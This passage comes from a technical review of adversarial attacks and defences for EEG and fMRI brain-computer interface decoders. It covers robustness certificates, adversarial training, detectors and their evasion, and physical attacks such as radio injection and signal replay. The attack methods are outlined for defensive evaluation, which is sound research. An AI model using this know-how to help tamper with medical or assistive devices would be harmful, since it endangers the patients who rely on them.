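Bindra compared the certificate with a PGD attack of 40 steps and two random starts, and also ran the attack on two classical decoders. CSP+LDA finds combinations of electrodes whose rhythms differ in strength between the movements, then classifies the movements with a linear rule. FBCSP+LDA does the same in eight frequency bands. On unperturbed data, CSP+LDA was 58.6% accurate and FBCSP+LDA was 61.7% accurate.

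| ε | EEGNet, points lost | CSP+LDA, points lost | FBCSP+LDA, points lost | EEGNet trials certified by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 25.7 | 33.5 | 24.4 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 42.3 | 51.8 | 43.4 | 0% |
| 1.00 | 56.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 0% |

EEGNet's scores moved by less than Lε at every budget and for all nine people. Bindra presents this as a certificate that passes while the decoder fails, and argues that certificates alone are not enough for deployment. That conclusion is reasonable, but the example supports it less than it seems to. If L is correct, the scores cannot move by more than Lε, however good or bad the decoder is, so passing this check doesn't show whether the decoder's answers are safe.

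The margin rule does address safety. It certified no trials at any nonzero budget, which would have given anyone who looked at the result a warning, but a very crude one. At ε = 0.05, EEGNet still classified 53.7% of trials correctly under attack, so its worst-case accuracy was between 0% and 53.7%. The two limits nearly meet only at ε = 1.0, where the attack left 3% of trials correctly classified. Bindra suggests that calculating L separately around real trials might give a more useful lower limit.

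The comparison also depends on how the attack measured the size of a change, which Bindra doesn't state. The margin rule above uses Euclidean length, and the attack probably did too, since Rehman and Shafique's max-norm attack did more damage with a nominally smaller budget. Under the max norm, ε = 0.25 would have allowed a Euclidean change of up to about 39 in a trial of 24,750 numbers, and a certificate for Euclidean changes up to 0.25 would not have covered it.

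### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing, which *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reviews, gives a certificate without a Lipschitz constant for the original network. The developer adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a trial, runs the decoder on each copy and takes the most common answer. If the winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other class gets at most p_B, no Euclidean change smaller than

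R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, R is about 0.13.

Smoothing might suit EEGNet, because noise at a strength of 0.1 changed only 16% of its answers in Bindra's stress test. It could plausibly certify some trials at budgets where the margin rule certified none, although Bindra did not try it. The guarantee would apply to the vote rather than to the original decoder, and the device would have to run the network many times for each decision. The certificate would also have a small chance of being wrong, because the vote shares come from a sample of noisy copies.

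A certificate covers only the kind and size of change it specifies. In a standardised trial with 1,125 samples per channel, silencing one channel is a Euclidean change of about 34, far beyond a budget of 0.25, so a certified decoder could still fail when an electrode comes loose. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof about a set of test examples doesn't extend to new ones, so a device would need to calculate a new certificate for every live trial.

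### What testers should publish

A tester should state the attack budget in both physical units and the decoder's own units. If a channel's running standard deviation is 10 microvolts, ε = 0.005 is 0.05 microvolts, but the conversion varies across channels and over time, so the report should give the range. Mohammadi and Zarei specify some of their faults in microvolts, such as contact noise of 25 to 200, but acknowledge that their attack budgets have no such scale. The report should also state how the size of the change is measured and at what stage it is introduced, since filtering and standardisation can remove or rescale it.

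Results for each user matter because an average can hide people for whom the decoder barely works. In Bindra's tests, EEGNet's accuracy without an attack averaged 59.4% across nine people, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. A 20-point loss could be tolerable for one of them but make the device useless for another.

Testers should calculate worst-case accuracy trial by trial. Suppose one attack fools the decoder on three trials out of ten and another fools it on three different trials. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 70%, but an attacker who can choose between them on each trial reduces it to 40%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a trial as robust only if the decoder gets it right under every attack in the test.

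Stress tests need the same care, because a summary of their results can obscure the worst failure. Mohammadi and Zarei provide a checklist, a file for the result of every run, and a template for a model card, which is a short summary that accompanies a detector. The card gives a range for each family of faults, but the lower end of the range is the average of each fault's worst result. If one fault in a family of four made a detector miss every seizure and the other three left detection at 57%, the range would start at 43% rather than 0%.

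## Adversarial training and detection of altered inputs

When an attack test shows that a decoder is fragile, its developers can train it on perturbed recordings until it classifies them correctly. They can also add a detector that flags recordings that seem altered. Researchers have tried both methods with EEG, and each has drawbacks that may not appear in the headline results.

### Training on the worst case

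Adversarial training looks for network parameters θ that solve

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss L that an attacker can cause on trial x with label y, using a perturbation δ within the budget ε. For the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low on average over the training trials (E denotes the average).

For each batch of training trials, the developer first holds the network fixed and computes perturbations with FGSM or PGD, then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the network to give the perturbed trials their correct labels. The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed.

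Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the protection depends on how good the training attack is. A 20-step PGD attack adds 20 gradient calculations to every update, which is why some developers settle for FGSM. Chen and Wu warn that new attack strategies may defeat a network trained against one kind of attack.

In an early comparison for EEG, *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested five versions of adversarial training on three datasets with three classifiers. They noted that nobody had yet designed a defence specifically for EEG.

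### Why clean accuracy often falls

The linear decoder shows why adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered trials. Suppose each entry of a trial averages +d in one class and −d in the other. An entry with weight w then adds |w|d to the correct class's average lead, but an attacker who can change each entry by up to ε can reduce that lead by |w|ε. If d is smaller than ε, an attack on the entry can remove more than the entry adds, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero.

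In this example, a decoder has one strong feature (d = 1) and 400 weak ones (d = 0.05 each). The background in each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the best ordinary decoder, which uses all 401 features, with one that uses only the strong feature.

| Decoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 features | 92% | 47% |
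| Strong feature only | 84% | 82% |

The weak features are informative, so dropping them lowers accuracy on unaltered trials by eight percentage points. This should matter more for EEG than for clear photographs, because EEG decoders rely so heavily on weak features. This explanation is also consistent with the behavior of Elimadi's small network, which dropped all its weak features when trained on perturbed inputs.

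*Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that the perturbed trials contaminate the training data. The two explanations are compatible, since a network trained on perturbed trials learns from recordings unlike those it will usually receive.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy, and it barely changed that of McClure and colleagues' fMRI network. Activity maps summarise many scans, so their signal is probably strong enough to survive a small perturbation.

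### Aligning sessions before training

Signal drift between sessions makes adversarial training harder for EEG. If "left hand" trials from one session resemble "right hand" trials from another, no decision boundary can leave a safe margin around both. In 2024, Chen, Wang and Wu tried to solve this with alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT), which makes the sessions more alike and then trains on perturbed trials.

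The first step is Euclidean alignment. Write Xᵢ for a trial with one row per channel and one column per time sample, and let n be the number of trials in a session. The session's mean covariance is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ Xᵢ Xᵢᵀ,

a table of how strongly each channel varies and how much each pair of channels varies together. (Band-pass filtering has already brought each channel's average close to zero.) Alignment replaces every trial in the session with

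X̃ᵢ = R^(−1/2) Xᵢ.

The mean covariance of the new trials is R^(−1/2) R R^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix. The channels in every session then have equal average strength and no average correlation. If a session had two uncorrelated channels, the first with four times the variance of the second, alignment would halve the amplitude of the first relative to the second. When channels are correlated, alignment also mixes them to remove the correlation.

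The calculation doesn't need labels of what the user intended, so a device can align a new user's recordings before any are labeled. It does need enough of those recordings to estimate R. An experimenter can use the whole session, but a live device has only the trials recorded so far.

Alignment also changes what a perturbation budget means. If a combination of channels has a variance of 0.01, alignment multiplies its signal by 10, along with anything an attacker has added to it. A decoder that resists changes of a given size after alignment may therefore be vulnerable to smaller changes made before alignment.

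### Whether accuracy and robustness rise together

Chen, Wang and Wu tested ABAT with EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN on five datasets covering imagined movement and responses to events such as flashes. They concluded that it can make a decoder both more accurate and more robust. The same group then published *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs* (Chen, Jia and Wu, 2025), a benchmark for comparing defences on aligned recordings. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment*, also from this group, reports a further gain in both accuracy and robustness from data augmentation, which creates extra training trials by altering existing ones.

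The claim that accuracy and robustness rise together could mean that ABAT outperforms an ordinary decoder trained on unaligned data, in which case alignment alone could explain the gain in accuracy. It could also mean that adversarial training itself raises accuracy once the data are aligned, which would be more surprising.

A later study from the group, *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026), provides a check on the second meaning. The researchers aligned each person's data for every method they compared, so the difference between ordinary and adversarial training shows the effect of the perturbed trials. They trained EEGNet on all but one person, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this for everyone. The table gives balanced accuracy on clean trials, with their own method, SAFE, in the last column.

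| Data | People | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement, 6 classes | 10 | 38.9% | 29.3% | 41.9% |
| Imagined movement, 4 classes (BCI Competition IV-2a) | 9 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| Imagined movement, 2 classes | 14 | 77.5% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| Target or non-target, healthy people | 10 | 80.8% | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Target or non-target, ALS patients | 8 | 70.8% | 69.6% | 71.5% |

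Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets, by between 1.3 and 9.6 points. On the fifth, it raised average clean accuracy by 0.3 points, but the effect varied widely between people. One person's accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, while another's fell from 42% to 37%.

These results show that alignment doesn't reliably remove the trade-off, but they don't refute ABAT. ABAT's experiments mostly tested decoders on later recordings from the same people, which is easier than testing on new people. The size of the training perturbations also matters. Jia and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 0.03 standard deviations, and a smaller budget might have reduced accuracy less, though it would also have given less protection. Anyone who reports that a defence raised accuracy should compare it with an aligned decoder that had no adversarial training.

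### What SAFE adds

SAFE had the highest average clean accuracy on every dataset, ahead of 14 other methods. It uses federated learning, in which each person's recordings stay on that person's own computer. The computers train local copies of the decoder and send only the network's parameters to a central server, which averages them. Jia and colleagues added three things to this arrangement:

- **Batch-specific normalisation.** EEGNet rescales its internal signals to a standard mean and spread. Networks normally fix the scaling values during training, but SAFE recalculates them for every batch of trials, including during testing.
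- **Adversarial training.** Each computer perturbs its own trials with FGSM.
- **Weight perturbation.** During training, SAFE also shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, and computes each update from there. This discourages solutions that work only for very precise weights.

Jia and colleagues removed these parts in turn on two datasets. "White-box" and "black-box" are average balanced accuracies under attacks of each kind.

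| Parts used | Six movements: clean | White-box | Black-box | Target or non-target, healthy people: clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 10.3% | 26.2% | 77.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Normalisation | 42.3% | 12.9% | 40.9% | 81.2% | 71.0% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial training | 26.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% | 79.2% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Normalisation and adversarial training | 40.7% | 25.0% | 40.1% | 80.4% | 73.8% | 79.6% |
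| All three | 41.9% | 27.8% | 41.3% | 81.6% | 75.1% | 80.4% |

The gain in clean accuracy comes mainly from the normalisation. Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points on the six movements, but by only 1.6 points when the normalisation was already in place. This supports the idea behind ABAT that adversarial training does less damage once the differences between people have been reduced. On the target data, adversarial training alone raised clean accuracy by two points. Jia and colleagues write that adversarial training or weight perturbation alone significantly reduced clean accuracy, but their figures support this only for adversarial training on the six movements.

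The SAFE paper also describes the losses under white-box attack as minor, which seems to understate them. On the six movements, SAFE's accuracy fell from 41.9% to 27.8%, where guessing gives 16.7%, so it lost more than half of its advantage over chance. The undefended decoder did far worse, at 10.3%. The attacks were a serious test, since they included PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

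The black-box results need more caution. With the normalisation alone and no adversarial training, accuracy on the six movements fell by only 1.4 points under black-box attack, but the white-box attacks pushed the same network's accuracy below chance. The black-box attacks must therefore have missed changes that would have worked. Both searched by submitting altered trials and observing the outputs. SAFE normalises test trials in batches of eight, so its output for one trial depends on the other seven, which may have disrupted the search. An attacker who computed perturbations on a substitute network would not depend on those queries, but Jia and colleagues didn't try this.

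The batches are also a practical problem, because a wheelchair can't wait for eight commands before carrying out the first. A live version would have to normalise each trial together with earlier ones.

### Robustness from the network's design

Developers can also look for a network architecture that resists attacks. Rehman and Shafique cite *Adversarial robust EEG-based brain-computer interfaces using a hierarchical convolutional neural network* (Samuel and colleagues, 2026) as an example. Architecture can make a difference, since ShallowCNN held up much better than EEGNet under the same PGD attack. But removing half of a network's weights weakened transferred attacks but not direct ones, so any claim that a new design is robust needs to be tested with direct attacks on that design.

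### Robust image features are a different matter

Some recent work on brain decoding uses adversarially trained networks for another purpose. CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web, turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that resembles the list for a matching caption. In CLIP-based brain decoding, a decoder uses a person's fMRI activity to predict the features of the picture they are looking at, and the system then finds the image whose features best match the prediction.

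Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, replaced the ordinary CLIP features with features from FARE and TeCoA, two versions of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially trained on images. They did not change the design or training of the decoder, a linear model that predicted 768 features from fMRI.

The robust features were easier to predict. On the main dataset, the best version raised the share of pictures identified at the first attempt by 13% relative to ordinary CLIP. Bok and colleagues also tested whether pictures that produce similar brain activity have similar features. The average score across four people was 0.285 for ordinary CLIP, 0.386 for TeCoA trained with a small budget and 0.425 for TeCoA trained with a larger one. FARE showed the same pattern, with smaller gains.

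Adversarial training of the image model does not make the brain decoder harder to attack. The training perturbations altered photographs, by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, and Bok and colleagues never attacked the fMRI data. A linear decoder trained to predict robust image features can still have large weights on its fMRI inputs, so a small change to the recording could change its prediction a lot.

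The study is more relevant to the dispute about non-robust features. If image features that break easily are also hard to find in brain activity, people may not use them. Bok and colleagues saw cases where the ordinary CLIP decoder seemed to rely on the background of a picture, but they found no clear statistical evidence that it did so more than the others. People may also use the background.

### Three ways to spot an altered trial

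A detector does not change the decoder, so it lowers accuracy on unaltered trials only when it rejects one by mistake. Chen and Wu (2022) were the first to study detectors for EEG. They adapted three methods from image recognition, each of which summarizes the network's response to a trial as a single number.

**Dropout uncertainty** measures how much the network's answer wavers. The detector runs the same trial T times, and each time it switches off a different random selection of the network's units. If sᵢ is the list of class scores from run i and s̄ is the average list, the uncertainty is

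U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ sᵢ·sᵢ − s̄·s̄.

U is the total variance of the scores across runs. It is zero if every run gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.32 if half the runs give those scores and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9. The method assumes that altered trials fall in regions where the network had little training data and its predictions are uncertain.

**Local intrinsic dimensionality** (LID) measures how a trial's neighbours are arranged. The detector compares the network's output for the trial with its outputs for a batch of other trials, and finds the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest. Then

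LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

If the neighbours lie along a line, doubling the distance includes twice as many of them. On a flat surface it includes four times as many, so a larger share of the neighbours are nearly as far away as the farthest one. The ratios rᵢ/r_k are then closer to 1, their logarithms are closer to zero and the LID is higher. Using LID for detection assumes that normal trials lie on a fairly simple surface and that a perturbation pushes a trial off it, to where the neighbours spread out in more directions.

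**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far the network's output f(x) is from the typical output for the nearest class:

M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ].

Here μ_c is the average output for class c in the training data and S is the covariance of the outputs around those averages. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal trials hardly vary. A very negative M means that the trial doesn't look typical of any class.

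For each method, Chen and Wu trained a simple classifier on equal numbers of normal and altered trials to decide which values were suspicious.

### How well the detectors worked

They tested the detectors on error feedback from 16 people and imagined movement from nine, with EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN. FGSM and PGD had a max-norm budget of 0.1. A third attack, which Carlini and Wagner devised for images, looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

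‖δ‖₂ + c · h(x + δ),

where h is positive as long as the correct class is still ahead, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Both PGD and this optimised attack reduced accuracy to almost zero. But the optimised attack's perturbations were far smaller, with an average Euclidean length of 1.16 against PGD's 11.87 for EEGNet on error feedback, and 0.39 against 6.75 on imagined movement.

The table gives each detector's AUC, the same measure as Zare's AUROC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Each cell shows the range across the three networks and, in the black-box rows, across three substitute models.

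| Attack and data | Dropout uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, error feedback | 0.94–0.998 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.71–0.94 |
| PGD, imagined movement | 0.66–0.92 | 0.56–0.95 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Optimised, error feedback | 0.70–0.77 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Optimised, imagined movement | 0.56–0.63 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Black-box, error feedback | 0.48–0.61 | 0.57–0.79 | 0.48–0.53 |
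| Black-box, imagined movement | 0.46–0.71 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.53–0.81 |

Half of the 18 scores for PGD were above 0.90, compared with four of the 18 for the optimised attack and none for the black-box attack. No detector was best in every case. Dropout uncertainty was nearly perfect for ShallowCNN on error feedback but scored only 0.66 for EEGNet on imagined movement, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.97.

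The black-box test was harder in that it included perturbations that had failed to fool the decoder, while the white-box tests counted only those that had succeeded. Missing a failed perturbation is harmless, so the low scores somewhat overstate the danger. But the black-box attacks often did serious damage. Perturbations made on one EEGNet cut another's balanced accuracy on error feedback from 65% to 14%, and the Mahalanobis detector's score for them was 0.51. LID held up best, perhaps because it doesn't depend on averages from the training data, which came from other people.

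Chen and Wu also trained the detectors on FGSM and tested them on the other attacks. Scores for PGD stayed about the same, but on error feedback the dropout detector's scores for the optimised attack fell to between 0.23 and 0.31, so far below 0.5 that the detector was ranking altered trials as safer than normal ones. Trained on the optimised attack itself, the same detector had scored 0.70 to 0.77, about as far above 0.5 as the new scores were below it. Uncertainty evidently separated the trials equally well both times but in opposite directions, so a rule learned from one attack can fail completely on another. FGSM probably pushed trials so far past the boundary that the network became highly confident in its wrong answer, while the optimised attack stopped just across the boundary, where the network is least confident.

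All these scores are probably higher than a device would achieve in real use, because Chen and Wu excluded normal trials that the decoder had misclassified. On imagined movement, the decoder classified only 45% of trials correctly. A device's detector would also receive the other 55%, and may well flag them as altered.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Chen and Wu did not test an attack designed to evade their detectors. Every attack they used tried only to fool the decoder, so whatever traces it left in the network's output were accidental. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to remove them, by minimising

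L(θ, x + δ, t) + λ D(x + δ),

where t is the class the attacker wants, D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much evasion matters. For the Mahalanobis detector, this means moving the network's output towards the average for class t, so that the altered trial looks typical of the wrong class. The dropout score varies from run to run, but the attacker can average its gradient over many runs.

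In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past all ten published image detectors they examined, mostly by adapting the attack's loss to the detector in this way. Dropout uncertainty was among the hardest to beat, which Chen and Wu cite as a reason for trying it, but the attack still succeeded by making larger changes to the images. A year later, Athalye and colleagues defeated LID along with other image defences.

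EEG might be different, since both the detector and the attacker work with noisier data, but there is no evidence that this favours the detector. The published AUC scores measure how well the detectors catch an attacker who doesn't know a detector is in use.

Chen and Wu suggest combining detection with adversarial training, because detectors are better at catching large perturbations and adversarial training works better against small ones. This is sensible, since adversarial training would force the attacker to make larger changes, which should be easier to detect. Jia and colleagues cite work by Gunawardena and colleagues that combined the two and improved robustness to black-box attacks. An attacker who knows about both defences would look for a perturbation large enough to fool the decoder but small enough to escape the detector. Measuring how often such a perturbation exists would require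 an attack that searches for one.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is altered, and that the detector catches 90% of altered inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones. Out of a million inputs:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | 100 | 90 |
| Normal inputs | 999,900 | 49,995 |
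| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,085 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are real, or about 0.2%. If the decoder makes one decision a second for eight hours a day, the user gets about 1,440 false alarms a day, one every 20 seconds, and fewer than three real ones. Users would soon ignore the alarms.

This hypothetical detector is also better than nearly all of those Chen and Wu tested. If suspicion scores for clean and altered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of altered inputs with 5% false alarms requires an AUC of about 0.98. In their main tests, only the dropout detector for ShallowCNN on error feedback reached that AUC, and only against FGSM and PGD.

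For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one normal input in 11,000. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of normal trials, but Chen and Wu's two datasets have about 5,000 each. A stricter threshold would also miss more attacks.

Attacks are easier to detect if the attacker alters many inputs in a row. The same detector raises an average of one alarm in 20 normal trials and 18 in 20 altered trials. A rule that responds only when at least 10 of the last 20 trials raise an alarm would catch nearly every sustained attack, and chance would trigger it in only about one in 90 million sets of 20 normal trials. That figure assumes that false alarms are independent, which they wouldn't be if a loose electrode or a tired user made a whole run of trials look abnormal. The rule would also miss an attacker who needs to change only one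 decision, such as a single wheelchair command at the top of a staircase.

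## Access to the signal and safeguards in clinical use

False alarms are easier to accept if real attacks are likely. No one appears to have publicly reported an attack on a brain decoder outside a laboratory. The nearest case did not involve a decoder. According to the Iranian news agency Mehr News (*مواظب باشید مغزتان هک نشود!*), attackers placed flashing animations on epilepsy websites in November 2007 and March 2008, causing severe seizures in visitors sensitive to them.

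The lack of reports is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because few people have used these devices for long. Alexander and Chu (2026) report in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* that China cleared the first implanted interface for clinical use only in March 2026. Tu (2026) found in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that studies of implants are small, sometimes share participants and often lack long-term follow-up. Even with perfect monitoring, seeing no attacks among 100 users would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

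Some attacks might also go unrecognised. Bagley and colleagues point out that an attacker could shift a decoder's inputs gradually over many sessions. Brain recordings drift anyway, so a clinician would probably recalibrate the device without suspecting an attack.

### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs a route to the signal or the decoder, the right timing, some knowledge of the decoder and a motive. Meng and colleagues called the earliest EEG attacks "mostly theoretical" because they were so hard to carry out on a live signal.

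Later attacks were more practical. The 2021 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* compares attacks by whether they need a new perturbation for each trial, a different one for each electrode, the whole trial in advance, or its exact start time. The pulse backdoor that Meng and colleagues developed needs none of these, and the review describes it as the most practical attack published by then. But the attacker still needs access to the training data and the live signal.

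Bagley and colleagues warn that ransomware could disable a prosthesis or a brain stimulator until someone pays. They cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks of all kinds in the first nine months of 2025. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) expect ordinary patients to face mostly unskilled opportunists, and prominent people to face more targeted attacks.

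A subtle perturbation helps an attacker who wants to pass off a false message as the user's own words, or a false diagnosis as the patient's real condition. It doesn't help an extortionist, whose victim has to know about the attack. Deception is likely to attract fewer attackers than extortion, but it would be harder to discover.

### Changing what the user sees

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022), in *Adversarial Stimuli*, altered the images on the user's screen rather than the recording. Seven people aged 23 to 31 wore a commercial headset with 14 electrodes and played Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They imagined throwing a ball to move the paddle up and kicking one to move it down. In the attack condition, the paddle and ball flickered 20 times a second at random intervals.

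In a warm-up version, the ball stayed still and each player had 12 chances to move the paddle as instructed. The average score fell from 6.3 to 3.7 when the flicker was on. (The article gives 3.17, but the seven individual scores average 3.71.) In the full game, the average number of hits fell from 17.1 to 8.0. All seven players did worse with the flicker in both versions.

The full-game score exaggerates the loss of control because a game ended after three minutes or once the player had missed more than five balls. If every game ended on the sixth miss, the players hit about 74% of balls normally and 57% with the flicker, which is a substantial drop but much smaller than the halving of the score.

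Upadhayay and Behzadan also concluded that the flicker did more harm under time pressure. However, they divided each player's loss in the warm-up by the maximum score of 12, but divided the loss in the full game by that player's normal score. Dividing by the normal score both times, as their formula specifies, gives average losses of 41% in the warm-up and 51% in the full game. The difference then falls just short of their threshold for statistical significance (t = 1.90, threshold 1.94).

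It's unclear why the flicker worked. It should have produced a brain response at 20 cycles per second, but Upadhayay and Behzadan found none. They did find weaker rhythms between 8 and 12 cycles per second, a range that decoders of imagined movement often use. A flickering ball may also be distracting or hard to follow. Having the same players use a joystick would have tested this, but the article reports no such test. It also doesn't report whether the order of the two conditions varied, so tiredness might explain part of the drop.

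The flicker was the same for everyone and did not depend on the decoder's gradient, so the experiment was closer to a stress test than to the attacks in earlier sections. The flicker made the players worse at the game, but the experiment did not test whether an attacker could use it to force a particular command.

### Sending false signals to the electrodes

Radio signals can alter an EEG recording before any software receives it. The wires of an EEG cap can act as antennas, and the amplifier can turn part of a radio signal into a false voltage that resembles a brain rhythm.

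In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) used this effect to attack a research device, an open-source device and a consumer headset. They made a speller type any character they chose, crashed a drone the user was controlling, and made a meditation program report false mental states. Bagley and colleagues add that the attack worked through walls and from about three metres away. This is the best evidence that someone can control an EEG decoder without access to its data or software. But a signal strong enough to override the user's own brain activity is not a small perturbation, and a technician watching the traces might notice it.

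In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) tested seizure detectors. They put electrodes on a watermelon, which conducts electricity roughly as a scalp does, and sent radio signals from about a metre away. They then rescaled the recorded interference and added it to stored EEG from a public dataset.

Six models were 97% to 99% accurate on the original recordings. Interference confined to 4–7 cycles per second, a normal range for brain activity, cut their accuracy to between 20% and 67%. The neural network was one of two models that scored exactly 20%. It labelled every recording a seizure, and 20% of the test recordings contained one. The errors were mostly false alarms, so the experiment is weaker evidence that an attacker could hide a real seizure. Because of the rescaling, it also doesn't show how powerful a transmitter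 would need to be to fool a detector connected to a patient.

The perturbations in most digital attacks could not reach the electrodes unchanged. FGSM sets the voltage at each electrode separately, but a voltage applied at one point on the scalp spreads to nearby electrodes. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* models this spread and limits the attacker to changes that look natural. The attacks still succeeded against EEGNet more than 50% of the time. An attacker therefore doesn't need separate control of every electrode, although delivering the perturbation to a moving person would be harder than calculating it.

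The skull weakens radio signals, so implanted electrodes have some protection from them. Bagley and colleagues warn that any external equipment connected to the implant is still exposed.

### Wireless links, software and training data

An attacker who can send data over a headset's wireless link may not need a perturbation. Tarkhani, Madhavapeddy and colleagues (2026), in *NERVE Attacks*, examined interfaces from the radio link to the trained model and found 17 new attacks. In one kind, the attacker records a real command and later replays it. In another, the attacker sends an artificial signal that the decoder accepts as brain activity.

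*Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a demonstration on a game from the 2024 Cybathlon, a competition for people who use assistive technology. Players move a cursor, steer a wheelchair and use a robotic arm to operate an ice machine. The team used replayed and artificial signals to take over all three tasks in about eight seconds. The weaknesses they found included unencrypted links and missing authentication (checking who sent the data). They also found that language models could supply the details needed to forge a signal, so an attacker would need little knowledge of neuroscience.

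Another attack delays or advances the signal by a fraction of a second, so that the decoder misses the part it needs. Madhavapeddy knows of no published protection against this attack, though it may not work equally well on every decoder. In Bindra's stress tests, a shift of about an eighth of a second barely affected EEGNet's accuracy in classifying imagined movements. A P300 speller is probably more vulnerable because it depends on the timing of the brain's response to each flash.

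Software attacks can be even simpler. The security company IOActive (2016) remotely crashed several EEG programs with techniques from the 1990s. Belgian researchers used inexpensive equipment to take control of an implanted neurostimulator, a device that sends electrical pulses into the brain (Elektor, *Scientists hack medical brain-computer interface*, 2018). The attack didn't involve a decoder, but it could have caused serious brain damage.

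An attacker can plant a backdoor during retraining as well as in the original dataset, because many decoders need regular updates to keep up with changes in the user's signals.

| Route | Access needed | Knowledge needed | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stimuli | The user's screen or surroundings | Little, if the aim is only to cause errors | Lower scores for seven people playing a game |
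| Radio signals | A transmitter within a few metres | The brain response that the decoder detects | Control of a speller, a drone and a meditation program |
| Wireless link | The ability to send data to the receiver | A recorded command, or a good imitation of one | Control of three tasks in a game |
| Software | The computer, the implant's settings or the update system | Possibly nothing about the decoder | Crashed EEG programs and a hijacked neurostimulator |
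| Training data | A way to supply some of the trials | The trigger, but not the finished decoder | Backdoors in decoders trained on public datasets |

### Do digital attacks overstate the danger?

Zhang and Wu placed their attack between the preprocessing and the network. Someone with that much access to a wheelchair's computer could probably just replace the decoder's "left" with "right". That requires no gradient and works every time. The attacker could also crash the program, hold it to ransom or replay an old command. On this view, papers that report how far FGSM lowers accuracy describe an attack that hardly anyone would bother to carry out, while many devices lack basic protection against easier ones. The studies of wireless links and EEG software strongly support this criticism.

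But the criticism applies only to attackers who can alter the output as easily as the input. A person with a radio transmitter can change the voltages at the electrodes without having direct control of the decoder's output. A supplier of training data may have no access to the device. Better security would also make attacks on the input relatively more attractive, because the electrodes still pick up whatever voltage reaches them, even if the manufacturer encrypts the link and the device accepts only approved software.

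Worst-case testing matters most when users can't notice or correct an error. A person playing a game can see the paddle go the wrong way and stop, but a patient who can communicate only through a speller, like those Zhang and colleagues had in mind, can't report the error. When doctors use EEG to look for awareness in an unresponsive patient, they don't know the right answer, so a wrong output may look plausible. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* also mentions military interfaces, where a false command could cause friendly fire.

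Digital tests can show how badly a decoder could fail, but not how likely that failure is. For most current devices, securing the link and the software should come first, because attacks on them are easier and already work. A worst-case test takes few resources and is still worth running for any decoder that controls dangerous equipment, informs a diagnosis or is someone's only means of communication. Testers should also run a version limited to changes that could reach the electrodes, because its results would be more relevant to a device whose software is well protected.

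### Matching safeguards to hazards

No trials appear to have measured how well safeguards protect users of these devices from attacks, or how much the safeguards slow users down. Bagley and colleagues describe the defences designed specifically for brain-computer interfaces as research prototypes. The table is therefore based mostly on how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Hazard it can reduce | What it would miss |
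|---|---|---|
| Authenticated, encrypted link | Forged or replayed data on the link | False signals that enter at the electrodes |
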